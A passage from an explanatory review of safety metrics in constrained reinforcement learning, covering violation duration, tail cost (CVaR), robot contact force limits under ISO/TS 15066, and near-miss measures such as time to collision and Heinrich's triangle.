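A batch that contains both episodes scores 0.6. If the worst episode in the next batch scores 0.2, the two batches average 0.4. In their experiments, Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC separately for each third of training and averaged only the highest tenth of the batch scores, to focus on the most prolonged violations.

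They tested it on their own small task, Circle2D, with episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden, and each step in the forbidden area has a cost of 1. The best permitted position is at the end of a corridor cut into the far side. The results below are for level 1, with a cost limit of 5 and three seeds. SAC-Lagrangian applies the adaptive penalty to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses experience from earlier in training.

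| Algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Episode cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 3.32 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 9.39 |

SAC-Lagrangian finished with about a third of TRPO-Lagrangian's cost, and only SAC-Lagrangian met the limit. Yet its worst violations were longer in every third of training. In the last third they lasted about 21 steps out of 50, against 11 for TRPO-Lagrangian. These results don't conflict, because the cost describes the finished policy and EMCC describes violations during training. EMCC matters to people near a robot that learns on site, since only they would be exposed to its training runs.

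Cost rate also covers training, but EMCC can distinguish between runs with the same cost rate. On level 3, CPO and WCSAC, a variant of soft actor-critic that constrains its worse episodes, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. After training, the ranking reversed. WCSAC's average episode cost was 0.01, while CPO's was 8.28, above the limit.

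The comparison between algorithms is flawed because their batches differed in size. On Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian's batches contained ten episodes and SAC-Lagrangian's contained one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode. TRPO-Lagrangian scored lower on Circle2D level 1 despite this disadvantage, so that finding stands. The results on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task are harder to interpret. TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher EMCC throughout, but its batches contained 20 episodes, so batch size may explain part of the gap.

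Eckel and colleagues explain that TRPO-Lagrangian had a low EMCC score on Circle2D because it went straight through the forbidden region instead of avoiding it, and the direct route happened to be short. They advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve, where a steady cost above the limit shows that the policy has converged on behavior that breaks the rule.

They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones. That is reasonable for a motor running too hot or a gripper closing on an arm, but a violation's duration is not the same as its severity. A robot that scrapes along a wall for 20 steps scores far worse than one that hits a person at full speed and bounces off within a single step.

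### Violation-depth profiles

A budget suits a resource that runs down with use, such as fuel. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) argue that many safety signals don't work like this. In their main experiments, simulated human bodies learn to walk under limits on joint torque and on the force between foot and ground, which should stay below 1.3 times body weight. Exceeding such a limit is a sign that the gait is deteriorating, and Milosevic and colleagues see no reason to count it against a budget.

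Their method gives less weight to current and future reward after each violation, as if the violation had made it less likely that the run would continue. Larger violations reduce the weight more. To find out when this agrees with an ordinary budget, they introduce the violation-depth profile. Imagine stopping a run at a random moment, with the same small chance at every step, and adding up the cost so far. For each level b, the profile shows how likely the sum is to be at least b. In symbols,

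P(G ≥ b) = (1 − γ) Ω(b),

where G is the cost accumulated by the stopping moment, Ω is the profile, and 1 − γ is the chance of stopping at each step. The area under the curve of P(G ≥ b) is the average cost, with later steps counting for less.

Suppose one policy always accumulates a cost of 10 by the stopping time, while another accumulates 100 in a tenth of cases and nothing in the rest. Both average 10, so a budget on average cost can't distinguish them. Plotting the probability of exceeding each cost does. The first policy's curve stays at 1 up to a cost of 10 and then drops to zero, while the second's stays at 0.1 up to 100.

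Milosevic and colleagues prove that their survival measure determines the average cost if the curve starts at 1 and decays exponentially. The curve generally doesn't have this form, and the average cost can then grow without limit while the survival measure stays the same. On Safety-Gymnasium, the curves for the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant came closest to the required shape. The curve for the Car robot on the Button task had roughly the right shape but started at the wrong height. On that task, one version of their method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward.

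"Depth" means accumulated cost, not how far a robot has driven into a Hazard or how badly it has hurt someone. With costs of 0 or 1, a depth of 30 means 30 violating steps of any kind. The profile keeps information that averaging would lose, but it can't recover the differences between events that the software discarded by recording each one as a 1.

### Force, pressure and the part of the body

Engineers who design robots to work beside people measure how hard the robot presses on a person, over what area, and on which part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, lists limits on force and pressure for 12 body regions. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this approach.

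The limits differ between sustained contact, where the robot traps a body part, and a brief blow, after which the body part can move away. For most regions the brief limit is twice the sustained one. The face and skull have no brief limit, because designers have to prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable. The specification also gives each region a stiffness and an effective mass, which is the mass that a blow sets in motion.

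| Body region | Sustained force limit | Brief force limit | Effective mass | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 40 kg | 25 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 75 kg | 50 N/mm |

One newton (N) is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple. To estimate the peak force of a blow, engineers treat the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k and solving for F gives

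F = v √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot.

Here v is the impact speed, k is the stiffness, and μ combines the effective masses of the body part and the robot. The robot's effective mass is its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. Doubling the speed doubles the force.

A robot arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload has an effective mass of 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg. If it hits a hand in free space at 1 metre per second, 1/μ is 1/0.6 + 1/12, so μ is 0.57 kg and the force is √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 207 N. A hand resting against a table can't move away, so μ is the robot's full 12 kg.

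| Contact at 1 m/s | μ | Peak force | Brief force limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in free space | 0.57 kg | 207 N | 280 N |
| Chest, free to move back | 9.2 kg | 480 N | 280 N |
| Hand against a table | 12 kg | 949 N | 280 N |

The first contact is within the force limit and the other two are well over it. The arm would have to slow to 0.58 metres per second to meet the limit for the chest, and to 0.30 for the hand on the table. If the arm kept pressing on the trapped hand, the lower sustained limit of 140 N would also apply. Each of these contacts would add 1 to a violation count, provided it lasted one time step.

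The shape of the tool matters too. A force of 207 N spread over 4 square centimetres of rounded padding produces a pressure of about 52 N per square centimetre. The same force on an edge with an area of half a square centimetre produces 414 N per square centimetre. The limit for a brief blow to the back of the hand is 400, so the same arm at the same speed exceeds the pressure limit even though it meets the force limit.

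The spring model leaves out much, including the force of motors that keep pushing after impact, so engineers also measure the force and pressure of contact. They use a device with a force sensor, a spring that matches the stiffness of the body region, a soft cover in place of skin and flesh, and a pressure-sensitive film or sensor. They drive the robot into it wherever contact is likely and record the peak force, the force that remains after the first half second, and the highest pressure. They may have to measure again when the robot gets a new tool or makes a new movement. This is awkward for a learned policy, which may reach the same place at a different speed each time, so engineers have to test at the highest speed that the robot's separate speed limiter allows.

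These limits also have weaknesses. The pressure values come from experiments in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt, so we can infer little from them about children or frail people. Exceeding a limit doesn't mean that an injury has occurred. A force limit is also a threshold, like a benchmark rule, so a pass doesn't show whether the robot pressed with 20 N or 270 N. But the test measures force in newtons, and an engineer can look up what that force does to a hand.

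Recording contact forces in Safety Gym would not provide the same information. By default, a gremlin is a cube with 20-centimetre sides and a density of 0.001. If the density is in kilograms per cubic metre, the usual unit in this physics engine, the cube has a mass of 8 milligrams. To measure severity, a benchmark would need objects with realistic masses and stiffness, and some model of a body.

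### Choosing weights, or refusing to

Defenders of binary costs can reply that grading brings in arbitrary numbers, while with 0 and 1 everyone at least knows what the software counted. MASA's *Cost Function*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, describes the usual design: the software attaches labels to a situation, and a function turns them into a single number. Suppose a designer sets the cost of a collision at 10 and the cost of a step spent close to an obstacle at 0.1. One collision then equals 100 steps of closeness, and the designer would find it hard to justify 100 over 1,000. The vase example also suggests that agents exploit whatever formula they train on.

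This objection has merit, but it also applies to binary costs. Giving every violation a cost of 1 is a choice of weights, and few people would defend giving the same weight to stepping over a line and crushing a hand.

Researchers can also try to learn the weights from people. In *TraCeS*, Low and Kumar (2025) assume that cost functions and budgets are often unknown or hard to specify, because the designer would have to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. They train a model on a small amount of labelled data to estimate how much each step contributed to safety. Nobody has to write a formula, but the people who label the data then make the judgment about severity.

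A simpler option is to report each severity class separately. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, already sorts possible harm into four severity classes, from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones. Here is how separate reporting might look for two invented policies, each tested for 1,000 episodes.

| Violating steps | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
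| Inside a marked zone, no contact | 20,000 | 26,000 |
| Contact below the force limit | 3,900 | 0 |
| Contact above the force limit | 100 | 0 |
| Average cost per episode | 24 | 26 |

With a budget of 25, A passes and B fails, although B never touched anyone. Readers of the full table can apply their own weights. If the first two classes keep a weight of 1, B ranks as safer when a step of contact above the force limit counts for more than 21 steps in a marked zone. Readers who set that weight above 21 can agree that B is safer without agreeing on an exact number. If one policy had fewer violations than another in every class, it would rank as safer under any positive weights.

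Much of this is possible with existing software. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element at every step, along with the combined cost, and Ray and colleagues chose to combine them all in a single constraint. The mathematical framework, which Ji and colleagues also describe, allows any number of cost functions, each with its own threshold. A designer could therefore set a loose limit for marked zones and a very strict one for hard contact, and train with a separate penalty weight for each.

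Separate classes have drawbacks too. Each class needs its own justified budget. An agent can learn to press with 279 N when the limit is 280 N, so the report should include peak forces as well as counts. The most severe class will usually contain the fewest events, which makes its rate the hardest to estimate.

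## Average cost and the worst episodes

Grading costs by severity changes each episode's total, but the usual constraint still limits only the average of those totals. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although its bad episodes reach four times that budget.

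Even an optimal policy can be this uneven. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which adds one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right, after which it collects no more of either. If damage may average up to 5 per episode, an optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at every choice. About one episode in six then reaches a damage of 10 or more, and one in 38 reaches 20. If the limit of 5 applies to every episode instead, the agent goes left exactly five times. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so a limit on average damage gives no reason to prefer the second.

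### The average of the worst tenth

Tail cost is the average cost of the worst given fraction of episodes. Its technical name is conditional value at risk (CVaR), and its formula is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

Here C is the total cost of an episode, α is the chosen fraction, and F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes stay at or below. With α = 0.1, the integral covers the costs from the 90th percentile upwards, and dividing by 0.1 turns it into an average. To estimate tail cost from 100 test episodes, Tetteh and Fleming sort them from cheapest to most expensive and average the last ten:

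(C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10.

They call a policy tail-safe if its tail cost is within the ordinary budget. The policy in their example has a tail cost of 100, so it fails. Measuring tail cost takes little extra work, since a hundred episodes amount to 100,000 time steps, or 1% of the ten million that Ray and colleagues used to train the Point robot.

The average cost does limit the tail cost. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can't account for more than the total, so the tail cost can't exceed ten times the average. A policy with an average of 25 could have a tail cost anywhere from 25 to 250. With an average of 2.5, the tail cost would be at most 25, which is within budget.

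### Limits on the share of episodes, or on all of them

A designer can also limit the share of episodes that exceed the budget, a form of chance constraint. A stricter rule requires every episode to stay within budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this rule as a requirement that the total cost be at most the limit with probability 1. Four hypothetical policies show how the rules differ.

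| Costs in 100 episodes | Average | Share over 25 | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in all 100 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 0 in 94, 30 in 6 | 1.8 | 6% | 18 |
| 0 in 90, 100 in 10 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 0 in 98, 1,000 in 2 | 20 | 2% | 200 |

All four policies pass on average cost, but only the first keeps every episode within budget. If at most 5% of episodes may exceed the budget, the second policy fails because of six small overruns, while the last passes despite being in violation throughout two episodes. With a limit of 25 on tail cost instead, the second policy passes and the last fails.

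The right safety limit depends on how much harm one bad episode could do. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give the example of planetary rovers, where a single violation could end the mission however well the rover behaves on average. *Saute RL* calls a limit on every episode "much stronger" than one on the average or the tail, but no finite number of tests can confirm that a policy meets it.

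Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the share of episodes that contain any violation. Training directly on this limit tended to stall, possibly because the agent received too little feedback, so they limited average cost instead. The probability of at least one violation in an episode can't exceed the average number of violating steps per episode, so an average cost of 0.01 or less guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. That limit is 2,500 times stricter than a budget of 25. It can also be far stricter than necessary, since a policy that violates for 1,000 steps in one of every 100 episodes still meets the 1% limit, with an average cost of 10. On a simulated squatting task for a humanoid robot, their method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian and performed the task about as well.

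### Tail costs of five standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of the episode costs for five algorithms that constrain average cost. Four appeared above, and the fifth, FOCOPS, enforces the same kind of limit with a different update. The tasks were level 1 and level 2 Goal and level 1 Button, all with the Point robot and a budget of 25. They tested the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and switched off the random variation in its actions. They averaged the results over runs.

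| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Average cost | Tail cost | Tail cost / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | Goal 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Goal 2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
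| SAC-Lagrangian | Goal 2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | Button 1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Button 1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of these results is tail-safe. Only CPO on the level 1 Goal task would pass the usual test, with an average cost of 19. Its worst ten episodes averaged 139 and contained about 73% of its violations, while the other 90 averaged less than 6. CPO also barely performed the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with more than 25 for the three best algorithms.

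The other eight rows also exceed the budget on average, so the averages alone would have shown that those policies were unsafe. The table is therefore better evidence that tails are large than that averages hide them. Its policies also trained for only one million steps, a tenth as many as in Ray and colleagues' experiments. Spoor and colleagues reduced PPO-Lagrangian's average cost to 25.52 on the level 1 Goal task, compared with 55 here. Better training might shrink some of these tails, but published averages don't show by how much.

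### When tighter constraints helped

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail within budget. They examined 38 training runs, 29 on level 1 Goal and nine on level 1 Button, covering four approaches:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) predicts whether a violation lies ahead and uses the prediction to decide when to pursue reward or how heavily to penalise cost.
- Budget as state (4 runs) shows the agent how much of its budget is left, as in *Saute RL*, and replaces its reward with a penalty once the budget is spent.
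- A tail-driven Lagrangian method (12 runs) sets the penalty weight from the tail of the ten most recent episodes. In some runs this meant the single worst one.
- A quantile critic (9 runs) is a network that predicts a range of possible future costs for each action, so that training can penalise the highest of them.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the agents stopped doing the task and their return fell towards zero before their worst episodes came within budget. On the Goal task, the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose as the penalty grew. On the Button task, it stayed between 200 and 420.

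Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the Hazards may lie where the task takes the robot, which would make it hard to penalise violations without also penalising progress. It is less obvious why a robot that achieves almost nothing should still have episodes with many violations. When they plotted cost over time for their own method on navigation tasks, violations in the worst episodes accumulated over long stretches. A robot that drifts into a Hazard and stalls there adds 1 to the cost at every remaining step, so stalling may partly explain the worst episodes.

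The results were much better on the four tasks where a running robot must keep to a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours promising but uncertain actions. On HalfCheetah it had a return of 2,868 and a tail cost of zero, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 and a tail cost of 597. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth had a tail cost of 28.3.

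Tail safety didn't always require a special method. Plain SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d, and it became tail-safe on the other two tasks when trained to a lower average cost limit (10 for HalfCheetah and 5 for Hopper). However, these lower-limit results come from only one attempt per setting, and the HalfCheetah return was just 1,693.

The successful cases all had many episodes that were both safe and productive. In a further test of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns. On the Button task, only 7% of episodes combined a high return with a cost within budget. One possible explanation is that a running robot can nearly always obey the limit by slowing down, while a navigating robot meets a new arrangement of obstacles each time. The experiments can't confirm this, because the tail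 was controllable in all of the running tasks and none of the navigation tasks.

To separate the two, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of Hazards in the level 1 Goal task and kept everything else the same. They trained one policy for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
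| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail cost rises with the number of Hazards, except for the policy with two. No policy is tail-safe, not even the one with a single Hazard. Each row comes from one training run, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Most of their other results come from three runs, and each run's tail cost is based on only ten episodes, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also note that they did not test camera images or several separate constraints.

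### Low cost through inactivity

The policy trained with two Hazards ranks first by share of episodes within budget, but it was unsafe. Its six failures must have had an average cost of at least 177, since the other four episodes in its worst ten had costs of no more than 25 each. It was also useless, since its return was slightly negative.

The benchmark's scoring rules can favour inactivity. Ray and colleagues rank every agent over budget below every agent within it, so a robot that starts clear of all Hazards and never moves ranks above TRPO-Lagrangian, which had a return of 25.7 but exceeded the budget. Measuring tail cost doesn't prevent this, because the worst tenth of a motionless robot's episodes can also have zero cost. In the *BCPPO* experiments (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), WCSAC had the lowest tail cost of seven methods on the Goal task and a return of −0.01.

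Training an agent to limit the cost of its worst episodes can make it more likely to do nothing. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) used a small maze with a cost limit of 5. The short path to the goal costs 2 when unguarded and 20 when a guard is present. The long path always costs 4. With a guard present in 10% of episodes, the short path costs 3.8 on average, so an agent that considers only the average takes it. An agent that must keep the worst 5% of episodes within the limit should take the long path, but WCSAC learned to do so in only three of ten training runs. It could get stuck and take neither path, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one and so hardly explored it. Their own method, ORAC, explores more optimistically and found the long path in eight of ten runs.

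A safety score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of task success. Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting how often episodes are safe and what return those episodes earn, along with the tail cost. Averaging safety and return separately is not enough, because a policy could earn all its reward in unsafe episodes and stand still in the rest. Standing still may also be unsafe outside the simulator. A delivery robot that stops in a fire exit may endanger people even if it has obeyed every rule about contact.

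### Different meanings of "tail"

Some methods do limit cost in the worst episodes of navigation tasks, at least by their own measure. McCarthy and colleagues shortened the level 1 Goal task to 400 steps and set the budget at 10, the same 2.5% rate as 25 in 1,000. ORAC's tail cost, measured over the worst quarter of episodes, was 10.0, about two thirds lower than SAC-Lagrangian's 31.0. Its return was only 7% lower, at 32.8 compared with 35.1.

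This conflicts with the impression from the 38 failed runs that the tail can't be controlled on this task, but the two results aren't directly comparable. ORAC trained for five million steps in a modified simulation, and the worst quarter of episodes is an easier target than the worst tenth. If the worst quarter averages 10, the worst tenth could average up to 25.

Hou and colleagues report the worst 5% of 20 test episodes, which is a single episode. Of their 175 trained policies, 18 met the budget on average but exceeded it in their worst episode. They replaced the benchmark's costs with an artificial one, with a small penalty for large actions and a jump whenever the robot's sensor readings passed a threshold. They call it a stress test and "not a physical hazard model", so the count can't show how often the problem arises with ordinary violations.

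The method in *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats every overrun as equally bad. It divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1, so an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000. The paper defines tail feasibility as the share of episodes within budget over the last fifth of training. On the level 1 Goal task, SteinGate scored 98.7% and CPO 25.8%. SteinGate exceeded the budget less often, but the score doesn't show how far its other 1.3% of episodes went over.

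A method can also control tail cost during training without tail cost appearing in the results. Tetteh and Fleming point out that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adjusts its penalty according to tail cost but reports average cost in its benchmark tables. *Case Study*, a page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms, plots the distribution of episode costs during training. This is more informative than an average, but the plots omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a policy had no cost in 95 episodes and a cost of 200 in the other five, that filter would remove all five, and the plot would show no cost at all.

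### Harm outside the worst tenth

Tail cost fixes the problem of averaging across all episodes, but it still ranks episodes by the benchmark's own cost. An episode in which the robot sits in an empty Hazard for 300 steps falls in the worst tenth, while an episode with a single high-speed collision may have a cost of only 1 and fall in the other nine tenths. A policy could therefore lower its tail cost by replacing long stays in empty Hazards with high-speed collisions.

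The worst tenth also includes only events that the simulator can produce and that happened to occur in the test. An accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes would not appear in about 90% of 100-episode tests. Machine builders care about much rarer events, such as the dangerous failures that must stay below one per million hours at level d.

The ten worst episodes are still worth examining. Tetteh and Fleming started each test episode from a fixed random seed, so an engineer with the same software and the trained policy could replay all ten and see whether the robot was stuck in a circle or repeatedly hitting something. The replays would help the engineer judge severity, which the cost doesn't measure, but the engineer would also have to watch some of the low-cost episodes to find a brief, hard collision.

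## Near misses and safety margins

In some episodes, the robot will break no rule but almost hit something. The violation count for such an episode is zero, the same as for an episode the robot spends in an empty corner of the room.

A near miss is an event that came close to harm without causing it. Safety Gym counts some near misses as violations, adding them to the same total as actual collisions, and leaves out others. If a Hazard represents the top of a staircase, crossing its edge may be only a near miss, yet the agent receives a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside. A pillar adds cost only on contact, so an agent that passes one at full speed with a millimetre to spare receives none.

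Engineers also have to decide how close to an accident an event must come to count as a near miss. In nuclear power, detailed models of each plant let analysts calculate how likely a given fault was to damage the reactor core. The higher this probability, the closer the near miss, as *The fair reward problem* (2019) explains. Few robot builders have such a model. Road safety researchers generally use distances and times instead, and *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes their usual scheme. An interaction is any encounter between road users, a conflict is an interaction that approaches a collision, and a near miss is a conflict severe enough to deserve review, usually because some measure has crossed a threshold.

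### Measures of closeness

Four common measures can be calculated from positions, speeds and times alone. Here d is the gap between two surfaces, v is the speed at which that gap is closing, t₁ is the time one party leaves a patch of ground, and t₂ is the time the other enters it.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum distance | smallest d during the episode |
| Time to collision | d / v |
| Required deceleration | v² / 2d |
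| Post-encroachment time | t₂ − t₁ |

Minimum distance ignores speed, although a 5 cm gap is far more alarming with a forklift than with an arm that is barely moving. Time to collision includes speed, and road researchers often treat values below 1.5 seconds as critical. But it assumes that both parties keep their speed and direction, so it is infinite for a robot moving fast alongside a person 5 cm away. The simple formula also assumes motion along one line. For turning and crossing paths, researchers predict where both outlines will be and find the first moment they overlap. Salah and colleagues report that the simple formula can differ from this method by about 20% even at critical values.

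Required deceleration is the constant deceleration that would just prevent a collision with a stationary object. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Setting this equal to d, the distance to the object, gives a required deceleration of v²/(2d). An engineer can compare this directly with the maximum deceleration the brakes can produce.

Post-encroachment time, the gap between one party leaving a spot and another reaching it, works well for crossing paths. If a delivery robot clears a corridor junction 0.4 seconds before a nurse walks through it, the two may never have been on a collision course, but the margin was still small. The measure can only be calculated after the event, so it can't serve as a warning, but it can still be used to score a finished episode.

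The fifth measure works for any rule that someone can write in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time. An example is "always stay at least half a metre from people". Each trajectory gets a robustness value, which is positive if it keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size is roughly how far the trajectory could shift before the verdict changed, according to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the recipe. For a simple condition, take the difference between the value and its threshold. For "and", take the smaller of two robustness values, for "or" the larger, and for "not" reverse the sign. "Always" means taking the minimum over time. The half-metre rule therefore has the robustness

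ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 0.5).

A more realistic rule might require the robot to be either 2 metres away from people or moving slower than 0.3 metres per second:

ρ = min over t of max(d(t) − 2, 0.3 − s(t)),

where s is the robot's speed. If its worst moment comes 1 metre from someone at 0.1 metres per second, ρ is max(−1, 0.2) = 0.2, so it kept the rule. That 0.2 is in metres per second, while at another moment the larger term might be in metres, and the formula compares them as if they were the same unit. Someone has to decide how much speed is worth how much distance, which is the weighting problem of graded costs again.

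### Two drives with zero violations

Suppose two robots drive towards a pillar at 1 metre per second and brake at 2 metres per second squared, so each needs 25 cm to stop. Robot A starts braking 75 cm from the pillar and robot B at 26 cm, so A stops with 50 cm to spare and B with 1 cm.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum distance | 50 cm | 1 cm |
| Lowest time to collision | 0.75 s | 0.10 s |
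| Highest required deceleration | 0.67 m/s² | 1.92 m/s² |
| Outcome if the sensor lags by 0.1 s | stops 40 cm away | hits the pillar at 0.6 m/s |
| Outcome if the sensor reads 5 cm too far | stops 45 cm away | hits the pillar at 0.4 m/s |

With a lag of 0.1 seconds, each robot travels 10 cm further before it brakes. That leaves B only 16 cm to brake in, so it hits the pillar at √(1 − 2 × 2 × 0.16) = 0.6 metres per second. Robot A could tolerate a lag of 0.5 seconds, and B only 0.01 seconds. This tolerance of delay is closely related to temporal robustness. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies temporal robustness and calls the distance-like value above spatial robustness.

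A designer could instead write the margin into the rule. If the rule is to stay at least 5 cm from the pillar, A has a robustness of 0.45 metres and B has −0.04 metres, so B's drive becomes a violation. But a robot that stops 5.1 cm away then has the same violation count as A.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, found a similar difference in trained policies. A simulated robot arm had to reach past two virtual pillars without observing their size or exact position. Both versions of the reward penalised collisions, and one also penalised coming within 8 cm of a pillar or rising above its top. Hao trained 30 policies with each reward on pillars of 3 cm radius, then tested them on thicker ones. The table gives the share of episodes in which the arm reached its goal without a collision.

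| Pillar radius | Collision penalty only | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 3.5 cm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 4.0 cm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 5.5 cm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

At the training radius, the difference in safe success was not statistically significant, so the two groups would have scored about the same on a test of it. Collision rates differed slightly, at 4% and zero in the last check during training. The minimum clearances differed much more clearly, at 9.6 mm and 47.9 mm. The arm couldn't observe the pillars, so it followed the same paths whatever their size, and any increase in radius reduced the clearance by the same amount. A policy that could sense the pillars might have adjusted its paths.

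The wider margin made paths about 19% longer, and the arm reached fewer of the most distant goals. A heavier collision penalty was a poor substitute for the wider margin. When Hao raised the penalty fiftyfold, average clearance rose only to 17.3 mm, and safe success on the thickest pillars was 18.0%.

Average clearance can also mislead. With pillars of 3.5 cm radius, the first group had an average minimum clearance of nearly 5 mm but collided in 30% of episodes. A benchmark that logs margins should report the smallest margins as well as the mean.

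### Heinrich's triangle

Hao's experiment shows that a thin margin can predict failure when one particular thing changes. Safety engineers often claim more broadly that near misses predict accidents. They assume that near misses have the same causes as accidents and happen much more often, so a short period of operation produces enough of them to count. If both premises hold, an operator can learn about accident risk before anyone gets hurt.

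Near-crashes are more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a large American study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Herbert Heinrich, who analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents around 1930. He proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury, a ratio that safety managers draw as a triangle. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews the criticism. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio, and a study in healthcare found no fixed ratio. Manuele argued that severe injuries often occur without any warning from minor ones. Studies that compared the causes of minor and severe incidents have reached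 opposite conclusions. *Preventing death on the job* (Nash, 2008) reported the practical worry behind the debate, that many companies had reduced their total injury rates while the number of deaths continued as before.

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next, using data on 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012, a period with 668 fatal events. Each near miss was associated with an 8% higher chance of a fatal event, and each permanently disabling injury with a chance 6.6 times as high. Large mines have more incidents of every kind, and adjusting for hours worked reduced the increases to 2% and 37%. Both remained statistically significant, but the effects of the less serious injuries did not.

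Moore and colleagues calculate that about 83 near misses predict future deaths as strongly as one disabling injury. They divide the percentage effect of an injury by that of a near miss, but effects multiply in this type of model, so about 25 near misses would be enough. By either estimate, near misses carried some information about future deaths, though each one carried little.

Their data also cast doubt on the premise of shared causes.

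| Cause | Share of near misses | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Roof fall | 73.2% | 8.8% |
| Hoisting | 13.5% | outside the top ten |
| Powered haulage | 0.4% | 28.9% |
| Machinery | outside the top ten | 18.8% |

Much of this mismatch probably comes from the reporting rules. As Yorio and Moore describe them, mines must report an unplanned roof fall or a hoist failure even if nobody is hurt, but not a truck that nearly runs someone over. A benchmark's cost function likewise determines which close calls count. The number of reported near misses may still predict deaths if badly run mines have more of both, but a manager who prevented every reported near miss would have done little to keep trucks from hitting people.

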